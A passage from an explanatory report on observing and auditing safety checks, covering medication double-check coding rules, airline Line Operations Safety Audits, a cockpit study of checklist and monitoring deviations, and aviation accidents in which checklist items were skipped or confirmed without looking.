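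2. Fix a rule for priming. Specify what the first nurse may say when asking for help. "Can you check something for me?" gives nothing away, while naming the drug or the dose does. Then record priming separately for each component. With this information, the auditor can distinguish a check with one slip from one where the second nurse only agreed. The auditor may also decide to require independence only for calculations, as the Derby policy did.

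3. Fix a rule for timing. For an injection, the check should normally finish before any of the drug reaches the patient. Infusions are more complicated because nurses can change the rate later. At six of the hospitals that Klopotowska and colleagues visited, nurses checked the settings of all running pumps at the start of each shift. This saved time and reduced interruptions, but a wrong rate could go unnoticed for longer, and the arrangement did not suit injections or short infusions. The scheme has to say whether a round like this counts as the second check. It should also say when a signature counts. The Dutch observers accepted one only if the nurse had signed both just before and just after giving the drug.

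4. Decide how to score partial checks. One option is to count a check only if every component is done, which gives 48% for the Dutch second check. Another is to take the average across the components, which gives 69% for the same observations. The choice matters even more for a long procedure. Schutijser, Klopotowska and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse compliance with a protocol for safe injectable medication administration*, whose count for the second audit covers 372 doses at 16 hospitals, found that nurses completed 7.6 of the nine steps on average, or 84%, but all nine for only 22% of doses. It is best to publish both figures along with the result for each component, so that readers can see which parts staff leave out.

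5. Pilot the scheme. Have two observers score the same checks without conferring, discuss every disagreement and rewrite the rules that caused it. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when one category is very common. If two observers assigned categories at random in the Sydney proportions, they would still agree on about 86% of doses. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In Sydney, the observers practised until each of them scored above 0.76 for the type of double-check against a designated lead observer. The pilot should include staged examples of rare categories, because observers on those wards would have had to watch about a hundred required checks to see one independent one. Leave the pilot observations out of the final results, as Alsulami did, since the rules may have changed after the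 observers made them.

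## Sending observers into normal work: the airline method

Even a good coding scheme is of little use if people work differently when observed. Airlines faced this problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to know how pilots flew outside of examinations. They adopted the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observers see.

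### Where LOSA came from

Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), who developed the method, describe its history in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*. In 1994 Delta Air Lines had a new course in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate, divide the work and check each other. Delta's managers wanted to know whether pilots used the training on ordinary flights, but they had seen crews only in simulators and on line checks, where an examiner rides along. Observers from Delta and the University of Texas watched more than 450 flights in three months. A letter had told the pilots that these were not check rides and that the notes would go straight to the university.

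In 1996 the Texas team and Continental Airlines widened the audit from teamwork to the hazards and mistakes that crews deal with on each flight. Continental repeated the audit in 2000, and its human factors manager reported better use of checklists and 70% fewer approaches that failed the airline's stability criteria. Continental had changed its training and procedures between the two audits and had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the audit.

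The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, then published a manual, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed with its own guide, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006). The official guidance has hardly changed since. ICAO was still selling the first edition of its manual in April 2025, and the FAA still listed its guide as active in April 2026.

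Klinect founded the LOSA Collaborative in 2001 to run audits for airlines, and by 2016 the company had collected more than 25,000 observations. Much of the published case for LOSA comes from people who developed or sell it.

### How to run one

The FAA and ICAO guides and Klinect and colleagues describe much the same procedure:

1. Reach an agreement. Managers and the pilots' union sign a promise that nobody will use the observations for discipline. Every pilot gets a letter about a month before the audit and a reminder a week before. The FAA advises waiting at least a year after a major accident, because pilots will be unusually sensitive to observers.
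2. Choose the observers. Management and the union each write a list of acceptable people, and those on both lists can take part. Most should be ordinary pilots from the same airline. A few outsiders help, because the airline's own staff may no longer notice its oddities.
3. Train them. Observers spend two or three days in a classroom, where they practise coding written scenarios. They then watch one or two flights and go through their notes with a trainer.
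4. Ask the crew. The observer explains the audit, asks for permission and walks away so that the pilots can discuss it. If they refuse, the observer finds another flight and asks no questions.
5. Watch quietly. The observer sits in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and jots brief notes in a pocket notebook. Filling in the form there would distract the pilots. The observer interrupts only if the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger. Crews often ask afterwards how they did, and the observer politely declines to say.
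6. Write up the flight. The observer writes an account of each phase and then codes the events in it. This often takes three to four hours, so nobody should observe more than two flights a day or about 15 in total.
7. Check the notes. An analyst compares the codes with the written account and corrects them. A small group from the airline and the union then compares every recorded error with the manuals. If an observer has noted a missed callout that no manual requires, the group deletes it.
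8. Report back. Managers receive the main patterns, and pilots receive a summary along with the airline's plans. The airline repeats the audit about three years later.

### What the ten characteristics are for

Klinect and colleagues list ten operating characteristics and do not consider an audit a LOSA unless it has all of them. They fall into four groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Operating characteristics |
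|---|---|
| Access | Jump-seat observations on normal flights; voluntary participation |
| Trust | Anonymous and confidential data; joint sponsorship by management and pilots; trusted and trained observers; a trusted place to keep the data |
| Data quality | A form designed around safety; group review of the data |
| Use | Targets for improvement drawn from the data; feedback to pilots |

Without access to normal flights, an audit measures how well pilots can perform rather than how they usually perform. ICAO points out that crews on a real flight have to balance safety against the schedule, while in training they only have to be safe. An audit of training flights could therefore show that pilots know a checklist, but not whether they finish it when they are running late. Letting crews refuse observation also helps the airline detect mistrust. If many crews decline, Klinect and colleagues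 recommend suspending the audit until the airline has dealt with the mistrust.

If pilots suspect the notes could reach their managers, they may give what the FAA calls an "angel" performance. A single disciplinary case could end an airline's programme. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot who had been disciplined over anything seen in more than 2,200 LOSA flights. It matters who keeps the observers' forms, because leaving out names, dates and flight numbers does not fully protect a crew. The standard form includes the route, aircraft type and arrival time, from which a manager at a small airline might guess who was flying.

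When data quality is poor, managers can dismiss unwelcome results by pointing to a few obvious mistakes. The group review removes those mistakes before anyone calculates a rate. It also gives people from the airline the power to delete findings, so the union should take part and the group should use the written manuals to decide each case.

The last two characteristics are about how the airline uses the results. If pilots hear nothing after an audit, they will assume that nothing came of it and may be less willing to take part in the next one. The airline also has to work out what the patterns mean. In the FAA's example, if 5% of crews get a callout wrong, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50% do, it probably lies with the procedure. The FAA warns that crews may complete more checklists after an audit without catching any more errors.

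### Threat and error management

The standard observation form uses the threat and error management model. A threat is something the crew did not cause that complicates the flight and needs their attention, such as a thunderstorm or a fuelling mistake by ground staff. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from what they or the airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or configuration that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the safety margin.

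The observer records how the crew responded to each event and what happened next. In ICAO's terms, a crew traps an error by noticing and dealing with it before it has any consequences. A crew can also make the error worse, or fail to respond because they missed or ignored it.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) includes a completed sample form for a Boeing 757 flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. Before departure, the captain was in a rush and kept interrupting the first officer, who was new to the aircraft, with casual conversation. The first officer forgot to set the airspeed bugs, which mark important speeds on the airspeed indicator. The checklist before takeoff should have caught this, but the first officer skipped that item too. As the takeoff roll began, the first officer noticed and said, "Missed that one."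 The form codes the episode as a chain:

| Event | Type | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer does not set the airspeed bugs | Error (instruments) | None | A further error |
| First officer skips the checklist item | Error (checklist) | None | Undesired aircraft state |
| Takeoff roll begins with the wrong bug settings | Undesired aircraft state | First officer notices and corrects them | Inconsequential |

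The failed check has its own row, so an analyst can count how often checklists miss the errors they should catch. The crew trapped neither error but recovered from the result. Later in the flight, air traffic control cleared them to 27,000 feet and the first officer dialled in 23,000. The captain caught this on a cross-check, so the crew trapped that error.

LOSA counts a departure from procedure as an error even if it does no harm. In one of the FAA's training exercises, a first officer runs the whole descent checklist from memory, against the rules. The captain notices and lets it pass, and everything is set correctly. The right answer is one error, which the captain detected and ignored, with an inconsequential outcome. ICAO also counts deliberate rule-breaking as error, so "error" in LOSA covers much of what other researchers call deviations.

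### Check rides and flight data

On a check ride, an examiner decides whether a pilot meets the required standard. The FAA says LOSA observers record what happens and do not evaluate it. This is a little overstated, because the sample form also has them rate the crew from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding) on things such as leadership and cross-checking. But these ratings have no consequences for the pilots, which is the more important difference from a check ride.

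In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads data from the aircraft's recorders and looks for flights that went outside set limits. It can do this every day without putting an observer in the cockpit. The data show what the aircraft did, but usually not why. For example, they might show an unstable approach, while an observer could also report that air traffic control changed the runway late and that the crew rushed the checklist. The data also can't show whether a pilot looked at a switch before answering a checklist item.

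Observers can describe the circumstances of a mistake but cannot see what the pilot was thinking. For that, the FAA recommends the reports that pilots file voluntarily about their own flights. An airline can also use the three sources together. If observers find too many unstable approaches during a LOSA and the airline changes its procedures, it can use flight data to check whether approaches are improving without waiting for the next audit.

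### Maintenance and ramp work

Mechanics also sign for checks, and ramp crews, who load and service aircraft between flights, can damage them by mistake. These jobs are harder to observe than flying. Several people may be working around an aircraft on the ramp at once, whereas two pilots sit together in a small cockpit.

*Implementation Guideline for Maintenance Line Operations Safety Assessment (M-LOSA) and Ramp LOSA* (Ma and Rankin, 2012) keeps the main protections, including confidentiality, voluntary participation and observers who do the same job as the people they watch. More than 100 mechanics and ramp workers at five American airports helped test the forms and procedures. The guideline uses "assessment" instead of "audit" to encourage people to volunteer. The FAA argues that people follow the rules in front of an auditor but soon relax with a colleague.

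*Mining Maintenance Data* (Werfelman, 2013) describes the main practical differences between observing cockpit crews and observing maintenance and ramp workers. Cockpit observers write free text, while maintenance and ramp observers use structured checklists. The maintenance form covers a job from planning, through removing and installing a part, to testing it and closing up. One observer is usually enough for maintenance, but a complex task such as an engine change may need two. On the ramp, two or three observers cover the whole period between an aircraft's arrival and departure. The company keeps the data and needs no outside analyst, which saves money but requires workers to trust their employer with the forms.

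Werfelman also reports results from a British maintenance facility, where Marie Langer and Graham Braithwaite of Cranfield University found errors in 86% of observations. Most were inconsequential, but in 34% of observations they led to undesired states. Sometimes nobody had checked an area of the aircraft for damage, or staff had certified the work before completing every item on the checklist.

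Langer and Braithwaite argue that such a survey could have helped prevent an incident in 2003, when a large access door came off a Boeing 777 after takeoff from Gatwick. Investigators thought it likely that only one of the door's 13 catches had been fastened. Nine people had then carried out 11 walk-around inspections without noticing. If the faulty practice was common, as it may have been, observers would have had a good chance of seeing it during maintenance. They might have learned less from the walk-arounds, because an observer who did not look at the catches would have recorded an inspection that appeared complete.

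### Objections and replies

An audit is expensive. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the LOSA Collaborative charged about $50,000 for a small airline and $100,000 for a large one in 2005, and three-quarters of the fee covered checking and analysing the data and writing the report. The airline also has to release its observers from other work. ICAO assumes two domestic flights per observer per day, so 100 flights would take 50 working days of observers' time, plus training. That estimate looks low if each write-up takes three or four hours.

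An airline can reduce the cost of an audit by covering only part of its operation, as Continental did with its South American flights in 1998. For maintenance and ramp work, the FAA suggests scheduling observations as staffing allows, perhaps one per shift or two to three a week.

Another objection is that voluntary participation lets the worst crews avoid being observed. Klinect and colleagues reply that crews rarely refuse, though they give no rate. The fewer crews refuse, the less their absence can distort the results. If 5% of crews refuse and 10% of the others skip a check, the true rate for all crews is between 9.5% and 14.5%, depending on how many of the refusers skip it. Observers should therefore count refusals, which they can do without recording names. Compulsory observation would remove this uncertainty, but it would probably lead more pilots to change their behavior for the observer.

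Some safety specialists also object to learning mainly from what goes wrong. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that safety programmes typically study the absence of safety rather than its presence, and need to correct this negative bias. Samu and Kiernan, of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, likewise want airlines to learn from all operations instead of concentrating on accidents.

These criticisms apply less to LOSA than to accident investigations and incident reports, because LOSA observers watch ordinary flights and describe what crews do well. Continental, for instance, found that crews who said their actions aloud made fewer mistakes with the aircraft's automation. But the error codes have this bias, because a crew gets credit for trapping an error only after someone has made one. If a captain's careful planning prevents errors, that part of the form stays blank. Auditors of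 required checks can avoid this problem by recording completed checks as well as missed ones, which they have to do anyway to calculate a compliance rate.

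## What observers in the cockpit recorded

An ordinary LOSA covers everything a crew does on a flight, so its observers cannot follow each checklist item closely. Dismukes and Berman used similar methods to study checklists and monitoring in much more detail. Between 2005 and 2008, Berman sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines, 39 of them during a LOSA. He tried to note every deviation from the airline's manual, however minor, and whether anyone corrected it.

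Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists and 391 involved monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft, its systems and the other pilot's actions). The remaining 314 involved primary procedures for operating the aircraft, such as setting up equipment or programming the flight computer.

Every flight had at least one deviation, and one flight had 38. Crews that deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that some crews were less strict than others throughout. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22 deviations, compared with 14 for other crews, but there were only eight such flights. Crews running late did not deviate significantly more often.

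### Six kinds of checklist deviation

Most checklists at these airlines came after a flow, the practised sequence in which pilots set the controls, and repeated its most critical items. Dismukes and Berman sorted the 194 checklist deviations into six types:

| Deviation | Times observed | Times corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the flow and working straight from the checklist | 48 | 1 |
| Answering without properly looking | 43 | 7 |
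| Omitting an item, or doing it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Performing the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Not calling for the checklist | 13 | 10 |

One airline's flow for the descent included turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the cabin pressure and scanning the instruments for failure warnings. The checklist that followed repeated the first two items but not the scan. Most crews skipped the flow and went straight to the checklist, so they missed the scan and went through the other two items once instead of twice. So many crews did this that the procedure may not have suited real flights.

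The omitted and faulty items varied in importance. Some pilots said "set" when the manual required a number. Others answered the item on hydraulics after looking at the pump switches overhead but not at the pressure gauges in front of them. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, a magazine article on the same study, Berman and Dismukes (2010) suspect that many of these pilots did not realise they had left anything out.

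A checklist done at the wrong time can be hazardous. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down when both pilots needed to look outside. Another crew started a checklist at 10,000 feet when it was due at 18,000.

Pilots who recite a checklist from memory save time but lose the written list's protection against forgetting an item. In 10 of the 13 cases where a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the other pilot suggested running it, so these lapses did less harm than they might have.

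### Answering without looking

The 43 cases of answering without looking are the study's closest equivalent to a false signature. Some pilots replied without inspecting the item, some replied before looking, and some said an item was set when it was not. In one case, the first officer asked about the doors and the captain replied "Closed" while looking down at a flight bag. The rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake.

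Dismukes and Berman suggest that some pilots answer a checklist item from memory because they set the switch moments earlier, during the flow. Manuals are often unclear about whether the pilot has to look again. But pilots set the same switches on every flight, sometimes only a few hours apart, and can mistake a memory of the last flight for a memory of this one. The reply can also become so automatic that pilots give it without noticing that they haven't looked.

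Another explanation is "looking without seeing", in which people see what they expect to see. One captain answered "On" to an item about the air supply from the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine, while looking at a switch that was off. A hurried glance makes this mistake more likely. According to Dismukes and Berman, people need at least about 0.3 seconds to properly take in what they are looking at.

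Experience does not necessarily help. Because the switch is nearly always in the right position, pilots get no warning when their checking habits slip.

Dismukes and Berman call these explanations somewhat speculative, and they could not discuss the deviations with the crews. The count is also uncertain because Berman had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, not their eyes. The 43 cases are good evidence that experienced pilots sometimes confirm items they have not checked, even with an observer sitting behind them, but the cases do not give a reliable rate. Dismukes and Berman also do not report how many of the 43 answers were wrong.

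Degani and Wiener had described much the same behaviour in *Cockpit Checklists* in 1993. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one major American airline, without telling the crews exactly what they were studying. At night, some pilots took out the checklist card but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card without picking it up. Pilots often gave the correct reply as soon as they heard the challenge, especially when they were busy. Some pilots reading the items aloud never looked up from the card, and others read several items at once and got several replies in a row.

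According to Degani and Wiener, a checklist provides two kinds of backup. The crew looks again at controls they have already set, and each pilot watches the other do it. The second look is lost when a pilot replies from memory, and so is the cross-check if the other pilot keeps reading the card. When both happen on the same item, the pilots call it and answer it without either of them checking the control. Some pilots seem to have known that their checklists were unreliable, since several told Degani and Wiener that they ran through a private list from memory just before takeoff.

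Degani and Wiener did not try to estimate how often any of this happened, so their work is no basis for judging whether pilots had improved by the time of Berman's flights. But it makes it less likely that the later findings merely reflect one observer's judgement.

### How often someone corrected a deviation

Someone noticed and corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18%. These included 129 that the pilots corrected themselves (14% of all deviations), 17 that air traffic controllers caught, and 11 that Berman caught. On one flight, Berman pointed out an error after the first officer swapped the digits of a heading shortly before takeoff and the captain was too busy taxiing to verify it.

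The correction rate was 35% for deviations involving primary procedures, 14% for those involving checklists and 6% for those involving monitoring. When a pilot omitted a required verification, such as confirming a new altitude that the other pilot had entered, someone corrected the omission in only one of 113 cases.

A wrongly set switch stays visible until someone moves it, and it may set off a warning. Crews and others caught about half of those mistakes. An omitted verification leaves nothing to see, so the other pilot has to be watching at the right moment. The altitude is also usually correct, so nobody has a reason to go back and check it. The result therefore means that crews almost never made up for a skipped verification, not that 112 errors went uncaught.

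Crews can also miss an error while performing the check meant to catch it. On one flight, a first officer forgot to set the cabin pressurisation system to the correct mode. The crew then ran two checklists that covered the panel and missed the mistake both times. An incorrect pressurisation setting contributed to the crash of a Helios Airways flight in 2005.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights. Of 518 deviations, 460 (89%) had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while 44 led to an undesired aircraft state. Three of the 44 were omitted verifications, and one was a checklist response given without looking. This suggests that aviation's other safeguards usually make up for a missed check, but we cannot tell from 31 uneventful flights how often they fail.

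The most worrying omissions came during landing approaches. Crews flew 11 unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft's speed, flight path or configuration was outside the airline's limits. On eight, the crew continued below the height at which the rules required them to abandon the landing. The monitoring pilots had left out required callouts that might have prompted the right decision. All eight crews stabilised the aircraft before touching down, one at only 200 feet.

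Captains were better than first officers at catching the other pilot's deviations. When monitoring, captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, whereas first officers corrected 12.1% of the captains'. Captains and first officers corrected similar numbers of deviations (64 and 65), but first officers had more opportunities because they were the monitoring pilot on 37 of the 60 flights.

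Berman could not tell whether the first officers had failed to notice the deviations or had decided not to mention them. The answer affects what an airline should do, since training first officers to watch more carefully will not help those who are reluctant to correct a captain. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots of both ranks most often said they had let an error pass because it was minor. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it.

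### Rates per flight and per opportunity

Crews have so many opportunities to deviate that Dismukes and Berman think fifteen deviations per flight probably amounts to a rate well under 1% per opportunity. In their example, one aircraft type has 10 checklists containing 80 challenges and 117 responses. A pilot can get each of these 197 items wrong in several ways, such as using the wrong words or not looking at the control.

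The estimate is plausible, but it depends on what counts as an opportunity. If all 60 flights had used those checklists, the 194 checklist deviations would give these rates:

| What counts as one opportunity | Opportunities per flight | Deviation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each challenge, with its responses | 80 | 4.0% |
| Each challenge and each response | 197 | 1.6% |
| Each of three possible mistakes per challenge or response | 591 | 0.5% |

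The figure of three possible mistakes is an assumption, but it shows how easily the rate can move above or below 1%. The rate for all 15 deviations would be below 1% only if a flight had more than 1,500 opportunities for error. Dismukes and Berman did not count the opportunities for monitoring and primary procedures, so their figure is best read as a reminder that crews did most things correctly.

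Some checks also fail much more often than the average across thousands of actions. As an aircraft nears a new altitude, the monitoring pilot must call out "1,000 feet to go". Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time. Pilots have only a few seconds to make it, often while doing something else, and an automatic chime sounds at the same point. If the pilot spoke only after the chime, Berman counted the call as missed because it no longer provided an independent warning. This rate is more useful to an airline than the overall one because it concerns a specific check that the airline could redesign.

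The number of deviations per flight is useful for comparing flights that the same person observed in the same way, but it is a poor way to compare studies. An earlier analysis of 314 LOSA flights found 1.84 errors per flight, about an eighth of Berman's figure, and 36% of them were trapped. Dismukes and Berman attribute much of the difference to their effort to record even minor deviations, which pilots may not bother to correct. A more thorough auditor can therefore make the same crews look more careless and worse at catching mistakes.

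Berman's counts are not fully comparable with each other. He recorded more checklist and primary-procedure deviations on the aircraft he knew best, and he sometimes had to take notes when the crew was busiest. Only one observer could go on each flight, so nobody could test how consistently he judged what he saw. For these reasons, Dismukes and Berman do not compare airlines or aircraft types. Their results may not apply to aircraft with electronic checklists, because only one of the 60 flights used them.

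### Do intentional departures cause other errors?

Dismukes and Berman did not separate intentional deviations from slips, but LOSA observers try to. Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports results that James Klinect presented from more than 20,000 LOSA observations at over 70 airlines. On 49% of flights, the observer recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure, such as performing a checklist from memory. These flights also had more unintentional errors:

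| Intentional departures on the flight | Average unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

People in the industry often summarise the finding as two to three times as many errors, but they do not always make the same comparison. In the table, the increase is 1.9 times for one departure and 3.6 times for two or more. AIN's *Rogue Pilots or Just Bad Procedures* (2018) quotes the LOSA Collaborative as saying that flights with two or more departures have two to three times as many mismanaged threats, errors and undesired aircraft states as flights with none. NBAA (2015), the American business aviation association, says that crews who intentionally deviate make three times more errors on average.

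There are some reasons to think the departures from procedure cause errors. A crew that skips a checklist loses a chance to catch earlier mistakes, and errors rise with the number of departures. Flights in all three groups had about the same number of threats, so the crews who broke rules were probably not just facing harder conditions. This comparison is incomplete, though, because one thunderstorm can be much harder to deal with than another.

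Going by Klinect's figures, direct causation seems to explain only a small part of the difference. He said about 20% of intentional departures were linked to other errors. If each of those departures led to one more error, a single departure would add 0.2 errors to a flight on average. But flights with one departure had 1.8 more unintentional errors than flights with none. Direct causation could explain most of that gap only if the departures often led to several errors each, or if observers missed most of the links.

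Differences between crews could explain the rest. Suppose that half of all crews are careful and make one unintentional error per flight, while the other half are careless and make seven. The careful crews deliberately break a rule on a quarter of their flights, and the careless crews on three-quarters. Even if breaking a rule never causes an error, flights with a deliberately broken rule will average 5.5 unintentional errors and flights without one will average 2.5. The correlation between deviations before and after takeoff suggests that real crews differ in this way.

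The observers may contribute to the association too. An observer who notices more will record more errors of both kinds. Observers must also infer intent from what pilots say and do. If a crew misses the same altitude call four or five times in one phase of flight, LOSA observers code the missed calls together as one intentional departure. Crews who make many mistakes may therefore be more likely to have some classified as intentional.

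Poor procedures could also lead to both intentional departures and mistakes. AIN notes that pilots often depart from a badly written procedure because they think their own way is better. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) makes a similar case using 700 LOSA observations from the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command. Crews intentionally departed from procedure on 40% of flights but mismanaged such a departure on only 10% of flights, and this rarely led to an undesired aircraft state. The command used the results to simplify checklists and change procedures. Cord and Powell do not compare other errors on flights with and without intentional departures, so their data neither confirm nor contradict Klinect's association.

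An airline can use intentional departures from procedure as a sign of where other errors are likely, but it should not assume that stricter enforcement would cut those errors by half or more. Analysts could better test whether the departures cause errors by looking at the order of events within each flight. If reciting a checklist from memory causes errors, the extra errors should come after the recitation and involve items the checklist would have caught. If the extra errors are just as common earlier in the flight, the crew's general habits are a more likely explanation.

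## Accidents in which a checklist item was skipped or confirmed without looking

Missed checks rarely did any visible harm on the flights that Berman observed. Accident investigators, by contrast, begin with a flight that went wrong and try to work out which checks could have prevented the accident and whether the crew made them. The cockpit voice recorder picks up speech, alarms and sometimes the sound of a lever moving, while the flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, engine power and the positions of the controls. Investigators can therefore compare what a pilot said about a checklist item with the state of the aircraft at that moment.

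### Northwest 255: nobody started the checklist

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Pilots extend these panels, on the back and front edges of the wings, for extra lift at low speed. The aircraft barely climbed, hit a light pole and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded that the crew had not run the taxi checklist.

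Flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist. According to the NTSB's *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC, Detroit Metropolitan Wayne County Airport* (1988), the first officer had to extend the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi, and both pilots then had to check the setting and say it aloud. The cockpit voice recording contains neither callout. The captain never called for the checklist, and the first officer never asked about it, although the airline's rules required him to.

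The NTSB could not establish why the first officer left the flaps up, but the recording shows that he had other tasks at the time. Controllers had changed the runway, so he listened to a new weather broadcast and looked up whether the aircraft was light enough for the shorter runway. The captain then missed a turn. Northwest crews usually finished the taxi checklist within two minutes of starting to move. The NTSB believed that after these interruptions, the pilots thought they had already done the checklist.

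The same recording contains some checks that the pilots barely performed. Before the engines started, the captain had to confirm that three switches were on. The first officer read out the items, answered "They're all on" himself and announced that the checklist was complete. Three seconds later, the captain said, "On, on, on." The pilots also had to inspect the circuit breakers, some of which were behind the captain's seat, where the first officer could see them better than the captain could. The captain said "Checked", and the first officer went on to the next item about two seconds after finishing with the last.

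One of those breakers powered an alarm that should sound if a pilot applies takeoff power with the flaps in the wrong position. The alarm had no power and stayed silent. The NTSB suspected the breaker but could not tell whether someone had pulled it, whether it had tripped, or whether it looked closed but was not conducting. A careful inspection could have revealed either of the first two faults if it already existed, but not the third.

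The airline had moved "Flaps" to the taxi checklist but, to ease the transition, also kept it on the checklist that crews ran just before takeoff until December 1986. On the accident flight, the crew properly completed three of the four items that remained on the before-takeoff checklist. If that checklist had still included the flaps, one of the pilots might well have looked at the indicator.

Two Northwest first officers who watched the takeoff from other aircraft wrongly remembered seeing the flaps extended, and one added that this was normal. Observers, like checkers, can evidently see what they expect to see.

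The NTSB also learned that some Northwest crews tested their settings by briefly advancing the throttles while taxiing. If no alarm sounded, they assumed that the aircraft was ready. This test works only if the alarm is working, because a failed alarm is also silent. The NTSB found no sign that the crew of flight 255 had relied on this test.

### Flaps confirmed but not set: Dallas and Madrid

A year later, on 31 August 1988, Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth, again with its flaps and slats retracted. The Deseret News' *Crew Blamed in 1988 Crash of Delta Airliner Bound for S.L* (1989) reports that the Boeing 727 reached only 20 feet and was in the air for 22 seconds. Fourteen of the 108 people on board died.

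The crew in this accident ran the checklist. Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXIV* quotes the transcript, in which the second officer reads out "Flaps" and the first officer replies, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light", meaning the flaps were set to 15 degrees. But investigators found the flap handle in the "up" position and the mechanism that moves the flaps fully retracted, and the voice recorder had not picked up the sound of the handle moving.

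The recording cannot show whether the first officer answered without looking or looked and saw what he expected to see. Distraction may have contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that the pilots chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff, which violated federal regulations.

The takeoff alarm failed on this flight as well, apparently because of an intermittent fault. When the FAA then had airlines' Boeing 727s inspected, 35 of 1,190 aircraft (about 3%) had some anomaly in the alarm.

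According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), the NTSB voted 4 to 1 to blame the two pilots and the alarm, and said that the airline and the FAA had contributed. The pilots' union objected that the evidence was circumstantial. However, the handle, the flap mechanism and the recording all indicated that the crew had not set the flaps, which Delta had already conceded.

Both patterns occurred before Spanair flight 5022 crashed in Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 people. The aircraft was the same model as the one in Detroit, and again the alarm did not sound. Spanish investigators found that the captain had interrupted a checklist just before the flaps item by telling the first officer to request permission to taxi, so nobody read the item out. On the final checklist before takeoff, the first officer recited the expected flap setting, but neither pilot confirmed it on the instruments.

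### Helios 522: the same switch missed three times

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus for Athens with its pressurisation selector set to manual. Engineers had used that setting for a test overnight and had not switched it back to automatic. Greek investigators concluded that the pilots missed the setting during preflight preparations, on the checklist before engine start and again on the checklist after takeoff.

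As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned the crew that the cabin pressure was too low. The same horn warns of a wrong takeoff setting when the aircraft is on the ground, and the pilots misunderstood it. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died.

We don't know what the pilots said during the three checks. The voice recorder kept only the last half hour of a flight that lasted nearly three hours, so investigators inferred the missed checks from the position of the selector and how the flight developed.

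Three checks of the same switch can give much less protection than they seem to. Suppose each check misses a wrong setting 10% of the time. If the misses were independent, all three checks would fail together once in 1,000 times. But the same two pilots made all three checks, and they were used to finding the selector on automatic. If whatever caused the first miss also caused the others, all three would fail together almost as often as a single check, about once in ten times.

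### Bedford: what 175 earlier takeoffs showed

The Detroit voice recorder held about 32 minutes of sound. The pilots seemed comfortable running checklists informally, so the NTSB thought they had probably done so for a long time. It could not determine whether many other Northwest crews did the same, although the FAA had made 1,493 operational inspections of the airline's DC-9 fleet in roughly ten months before the crash. Investigators of a 2014 accident had a much longer record.

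On the evening of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people on board died. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock engaged. This lock holds the control surfaces still so that wind cannot damage them while the aircraft is parked.

Two checklist items should have prevented this accident. The crew had to release the lock when starting the engines and then do a control check, in which a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they will go in both directions. These surfaces make the aircraft pitch, roll and turn, and none of them can move freely with the lock on. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) reports that the flight data show no control check. The voice recorder picked up no mention of any checklist in the 11 minutes between the passengers' boarding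 and the aircraft's arrival at the runway.

Several later defences also failed:

- The throttles. The gust lock was meant to stop the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees, which would have made a takeoff impossible. On nine other G-IVs, the NTSB found that they could move between 18 and 24 degrees. The manufacturer had shown that the design met the rules by having engineers review the drawings, without testing the mechanism.
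- A message on the display. As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the pilots noticed and discussed an advisory about the rudder. The manual said that it required no action, and it did not mention the gust lock.
- A check during the takeoff roll. At 60 knots, the pilot should confirm that the control column has moved back from its forward position. This step was in a note in the flight manual, but not on the shorter checklist in the cockpit.
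- Stopping. The pilot flying realised that the lock was on and said so seven times in about 13 seconds. The crew could still have stopped on the paved surface if they had braked and cut the power within about 11 seconds of the first remark. They braked after 10 seconds but took another four to reduce power.

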